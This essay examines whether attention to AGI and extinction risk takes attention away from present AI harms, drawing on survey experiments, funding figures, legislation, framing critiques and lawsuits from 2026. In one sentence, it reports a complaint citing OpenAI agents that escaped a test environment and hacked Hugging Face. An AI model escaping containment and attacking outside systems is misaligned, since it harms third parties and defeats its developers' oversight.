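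A lottery could test whether discussion in one debate causes more discussion in the other, which tracing ideas would not show. Suppose 400 researchers who study present systems apply for 200 places on a course on AGI ethics, and the organisers choose at random. Three years later, investigators compare what the two groups have published. If those who attended wrote more about present systems than those who missed out, discussion of AGI stimulated discussion of present systems. If they wrote more about AGI and less about present systems, they only changed subjects. A second course, on present systems for people who study AGI, would test the opposite direction.

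This would take years, and volunteers for a course may be unusually open to new ideas. It would be much easier to start by reading the passages in which a quarter of ethics papers and two-fifths of safety papers refer to the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published their annotated data, so someone could check how many of those brief references credit the other field with an idea that the paper then uses.

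## Whether attention to AGI comes at the expense of present harms

The ethical debates about AI in general and about AGI can compete even though they seldom exchange ideas. Crawford called worries about superintelligence a distraction in 2016. Many more critics did so in 2023, after leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Within weeks of the statement, an editorial in *Nature* called for people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday because AI already poses risks.

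The charge can mean at least four things, depending on what talk about AGI takes away.

| What AGI talk takes | What would have to be true | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | People can only worry so much about AI, so fear of extinction replaces fear of bias or job loss | People who read about extinction become less concerned about present harms |
| Money and talent | Donors and researchers who chose AGI would otherwise have chosen present harms | Grants or careers that switched, or a fixed budget that both sides draw on |
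| Legislative time | Lawmakers can handle only a few AI bills, and those about AGI displace the others | A bill on present harms that stalled because lawmakers were busy with AGI |
| Control over how people see the problem | Whoever describes the problem decides which remedies and experts count, and AGI talk gives that power to AI companies | Inquiries, rules or news reports that leave out present harms because of how AGI talk describes AI |

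The claim that attention to AGI comes at the expense of present harms can be about public concern or about funding. Each version needs its own evidence, because a foundation could move its whole AI budget to AGI while voters worried about biased software as much as ever.

### Public concern

The best evidence is on public concern. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024, which recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York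 Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much impact they would have. Reading headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms. The adjusted P value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference this large if the headlines had no effect, after allowing for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

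| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

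The only result that clearly passes the usual test for statistical significance is an increase, the opposite of what distraction would produce. The fall of 0.42 in May only just missed significance. It didn't recur in the larger June experiment, so it was probably chance, but anyone who already believed in distraction could reasonably ask for the experiment to be repeated. Participants also thought existential risks would have about as much impact as present harms, which is a bit strange and raises doubts about how they understood the question.

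The article's title is stronger than its results. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi say they found no *consistent* evidence of distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said even more cautiously that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

Five headlines are also a weak dose. They moved beliefs about existential risk itself by only about a quarter of a point, so the experiments can't tell us much about someone who has read about AI doom every week for three years. And a rating scale doesn't force anyone to choose. A participant can give bias and extinction nine out of ten each, but can't give both the same evening of volunteering. (Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings too, but they tested the distraction hypothesis on the ratings.)

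The other three versions are mostly about institutions, which the experiments didn't study. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but lists agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions.

Warnings about extinction may compete poorly for public attention. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* argues that they have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about nearer harms such as lost jobs. If so, people who fear AGI have a reason of their own to want present harms in the news.

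### Money and talent

In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, Krakovna (2018) denied that the two efforts competed for money or people. Krakovna argued that donors such as Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk cared specifically about advanced AI and would not have funded other work, so the two efforts drew on separate, growing pools of money. Longer-term safety was also too small a field to drain talent from other fields, and people who cared about social justice would choose to work on algorithmic bias anyway. Krakovna did concede a trade-off in media attention, and would have been happy for journalists to stop writing about superintelligence altogether.

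That description was fair when the field was tiny, but the field has since grown. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp 2025), a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch from September 2025, puts Open Philanthropy's support for AI safety research at $336 million and presents this as a sign of misplaced priorities. But it gives no comparable figure for spending on present harms and doesn't show where the money would otherwise have gone. Open Philanthropy also funds global health and farm animal welfare, so the money may have come at the expense of those causes rather than work on AI's present harms.

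The other side's evidence is a little better but older. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Torben Swoboda, Prunkl and five others, points out that AI ethics organisations kept receiving grants after warnings of extinction became common in 2023. That August, for example, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant was $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount roughly quadrupled. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. These figures make a collapse in funding implausible, at least up to 2023, but they can't show whether the grants would have been larger without the competition.

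There is little beyond anecdote to show whether attention to AGI draws talent away from work on present harms. One possible example is a student interviewed by Bo and colleagues, whose adviser cared only about benchmark scores and reaching AGI. But that adviser wanted to build AGI, not to work on its ethics. Critics often treat the two as the same, though building AGI diverts far more money and people than AGI ethics does.

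Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that four nonprofits that sued the largest AI companies in November 2026 claim to have diverted effort from other planned work to deal with the harms threatened by new models. They had a legal reason to make this claim, because California's unfair competition law lets private parties sue only if they have lost money or property, and the state's supreme court has accepted that diverting an organisation's resources can count. They also attribute the diversion to the models, not to other people's discussion of AGI.

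### Legislative time

Swoboda and colleagues looked at what politicians had done about AI and found mostly measures against present harms. President Biden's 2023 executive order dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job displacement. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

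This is decent evidence that concern about AGI has not taken over the agenda. It is weaker evidence against a smaller effect, because a list of laws that passed omits any that were never drafted for lack of time.

AlgorithmWatch's best example is a fellowship programme funded by Open Philanthropy that placed a technology adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich became one of the four senators who led the Senate's AI forums in 2023 and 2024. Loi and colleagues call this a direct channel of influence, and it may well have been one. But only one of the nine forums was about guarding against doomsday, while others dealt with jobs, elections, and privacy.

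The British AI Safety Summit of 2023 is a stronger example for the critics. Swoboda and colleagues accept that it emphasised existential risk, and defend this by comparing it to a climate summit, which concentrates on global warming and leaves habitat loss to other summits. That is a sensible reason, but the summit had a fixed number of hours, and spending most of them on existential risk left fewer for present harms.

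### Who gets to define the problem

AlgorithmWatch mainly objects to how the debate is framed. Loi and colleagues argue that once people assume AGI is coming, they ask how to align it with human values and stop asking what kinds of AI they want, who should build them and under what constraints. Futurists then multiply even a small chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live, and conclude that it outweighs any present injustice. This conclusion looks neutral because everyone opposes extinction. A company can also point to its safety research as proof of responsibility and avoid answering for what its products do now.

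Loi and colleagues accept that work on accountability and work on long-term safety could in theory inform each other, which is close to what Graham claimed. They think this exchange fails when one side's method guarantees that its own problem always takes priority.

The objection works against arguments that rely on trillions of future lives. Many people who fear AGI don't rely on them, since some forecasts have it arriving within a few decades. Yet even if only people now alive were counted, present harms would usually total less than the harm expected from AGI. AlgorithmWatch's underlying disagreement is with adding up harms at all. It prefers to start from rights, which other people's gains can't simply outweigh. But an AI that killed everyone would violate rights too, so this approach also requires an estimate of how likely that is.

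The paper also says longtermists neglect slower routes to disaster, in which rights violations weaken democracy until governments can't coordinate against an existential threat. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that harms from existing systems may make other existential risks worse. Like Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, this gives people who care only about extinction a reason to work on some present harms, but not on those that matter to the people affected and are unlikely to bring down civilisation, such as a family being unfairly refused a flat.

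The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a harsher case in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). In Jaiswal's (2025) summary, they trace the push for AGI to seven ideologies whose initials form "TESCREAL", including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and trace those ideologies to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They say companies use talk of existential risk to present themselves as guardians of humanity while they exploit workers, release unsafe products and gather power.

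The weakest part of the TESCREAL critique is the history it traces from eugenics to AGI. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label tells us anything, and even an accurate history wouldn't show whether AGI is safe. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistics of correlation, yet researchers now use them to detect racial discrimination.

Gebru and Torres have a much better argument that doesn't depend on the history. Engineers can test a system with a defined job because they know what it should and shouldn't do, but nobody can write a complete set of tests for a machine meant to do everything. Developers do test general-purpose models for particular uses and dangers, so "untestable" goes too far. Still, OpenAI has reported that its tests missed new kinds of failure, which is just what one would expect if the argument is right.

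The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that companies can define the term to suit their own interests. It cites a report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. Under that definition, even a highly capable system wouldn't qualify if it couldn't make that much money.

Swoboda and colleagues reply to arguments of this kind by separating four alleged effects of talk about existential risk: hype and investment grow, executives dominate policy while asking to regulate themselves, companies steer discussion towards the future, and politicians follow their lead. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether the talk caused it, and whether it distracts anyone from present harms.

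They do best on causes. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear of extinction does. Executives dominated policy in the tobacco and energy industries too, usually by playing risks *down*. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they allow that some distraction may occur. (One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.)

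Their evidence about framing is thinner. They mention that Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model unacceptable and took the feature offline. This shows that a company will respond to public embarrassment, but not who decides which problems get attention the rest of the time. A better test would compare news reports of the same AI failure and check whether those that mention AGI are less likely to quote the people harmed by the failure.

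### The reverse charge

People worried about extinction can make the same complaint in reverse. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to the *Nature* editorial, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. On this view, the editors needed to argue that the probability of extinction was low enough to neglect, and could not dismiss it by pointing to harms that are already happening.

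That is right, but it doesn't show that work on present harms has taken anything from work on AGI. Showing this would take the same kinds of evidence as showing that attention to AGI comes at the expense of present harms. Newsom's veto offers a little evidence, since he objected that the bill overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as disruptive. But he also worried about burdening the state's AI companies, and it is hard to know which reason mattered more.

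### Judging a risk and the politics of risk

Much of this dispute conflates two questions that Sætra and Danaher (2023) try to separate in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*. The first is how likely and how serious a given risk is. The second is the political question of who benefits when people discuss that risk and whose problems are overlooked.

Critics point out that AI executives profit from talk of extinction. This is a strong reason not to let those executives write the rules, and a good reason to seek independent assessments of the risk, but it isn't evidence about how likely extinction is. Even if the risk proved to be real, that wouldn't be a reason to let the executives write the rules.

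Sætra and Danaher recommend managing AI risks in the ordinary way, by placing each one on a grid of likelihood and impact. They tentatively rate runaway AI as unlikely but very high in impact, and bias as very likely but lower in impact. A chemical company would plan for next month's spill and also for the possibility that its whole business model may become impossible in later decades, and they see no reason why AI policy can't cover both timescales too. Recognising a risk also doesn't commit an organisation to acting on it, since it can tolerate the risk instead of reducing it, passing it to someone else or stopping the activity that causes it. Both sides can then examine the claim that attention is scarce.

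The grid won't settle much by itself, because people disagree about where risks belong on it. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 1 in 4 chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", a probability few risk managers would call low. Sætra and Danaher admit that some critics regard the grid as political and would refuse to fill it in. The linguist Emily Bender, for one, has said that people who warn of existential risk are not natural allies of those who work on present harms.

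### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

Sætra and Danaher see a slim chance that people like Bender could accept a truce along lines suggested by Stix and Maas. The truce would be an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for a deal in which people agree on what to do without settling why. Countries with very different religions and ideologies accepted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights this way. Such a deal makes sense when a problem is urgent and the deeper argument shows no sign of ending. It could cover audits of algorithms or limits on military AI.

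Stix and Maas also warn that the deal may break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out what it depends on. It may cut short an argument that would have led both sides to a better policy. Worst of all, the two sides may agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI", which commits no one to anything.

Recent state laws on the largest AI developers seem suited to such a deal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028. People who fear an escaped superintelligence or a chatbot that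 harms teenagers can all want companies to report failures and let outsiders check their work.

SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risk, which it defines by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The hospital program that underrated Black patients' needs would not have been reportable, although it affected far more than 50 people. So the two sides can agree on "incident reporting" even though the definition covers almost only the harms that concern one of them. Legislators could fix this fairly easily by adding large-scale discrimination to the list of reportable incidents and covering the systems that cause it, since the state already has an office to receive the reports. The laws also don't prove that Stix and Maas's method works, because both camps could accept a measure without having negotiated it.

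The November 2026 lawsuit is a tougher test because the plaintiffs want much more. They include Public Citizen, a consumer group founded by Ralph Nader, and the Alliance for Secure AI. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under the California law against unfair business practices. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that they want an immediate ban on developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's best current model. They argue that the companies violate state policies on safe AI development, public nuisance and unauthorised access to computers. They also allege that developing AGI at all is unlawful, according to *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). No court had ruled on these claims when the suit was filed.

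The complaint draws on both debates. It cites a July break-in in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and the possibility that everyone on earth will die. It quotes the executives' own warnings as evidence against them. This counts against the theory that talk of extinction protects AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues had predicted that such talk would be a risky strategy for the companies.

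People could support the ban for incompatible reasons. One supporter might fear extinction, and another might agree with Gebru and Torres that the extinction story is a cover for corporate power and that nobody should build a machine too general to test. The demand is also specific, so it avoids the "responsible AI" problem.

Supporters of a freeze on AI development would probably not stay in agreement for long after winning one. A freeze at today's level would leave every current product on sale, including chatbots that flatter people and software that misjudges them. If a company later proved that it could control a stronger model, supporters who feared extinction might let it go ahead, but those who objected to corporate power would have no reason to.

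Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. According to the Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, the states want financial penalties and an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. A present harm seems to have given officials an occasion to act on a worry about AGI, as one would expect from the forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. The order would be less straightforward than the penalties, because a judge who granted it would have to decide whose values it meant.
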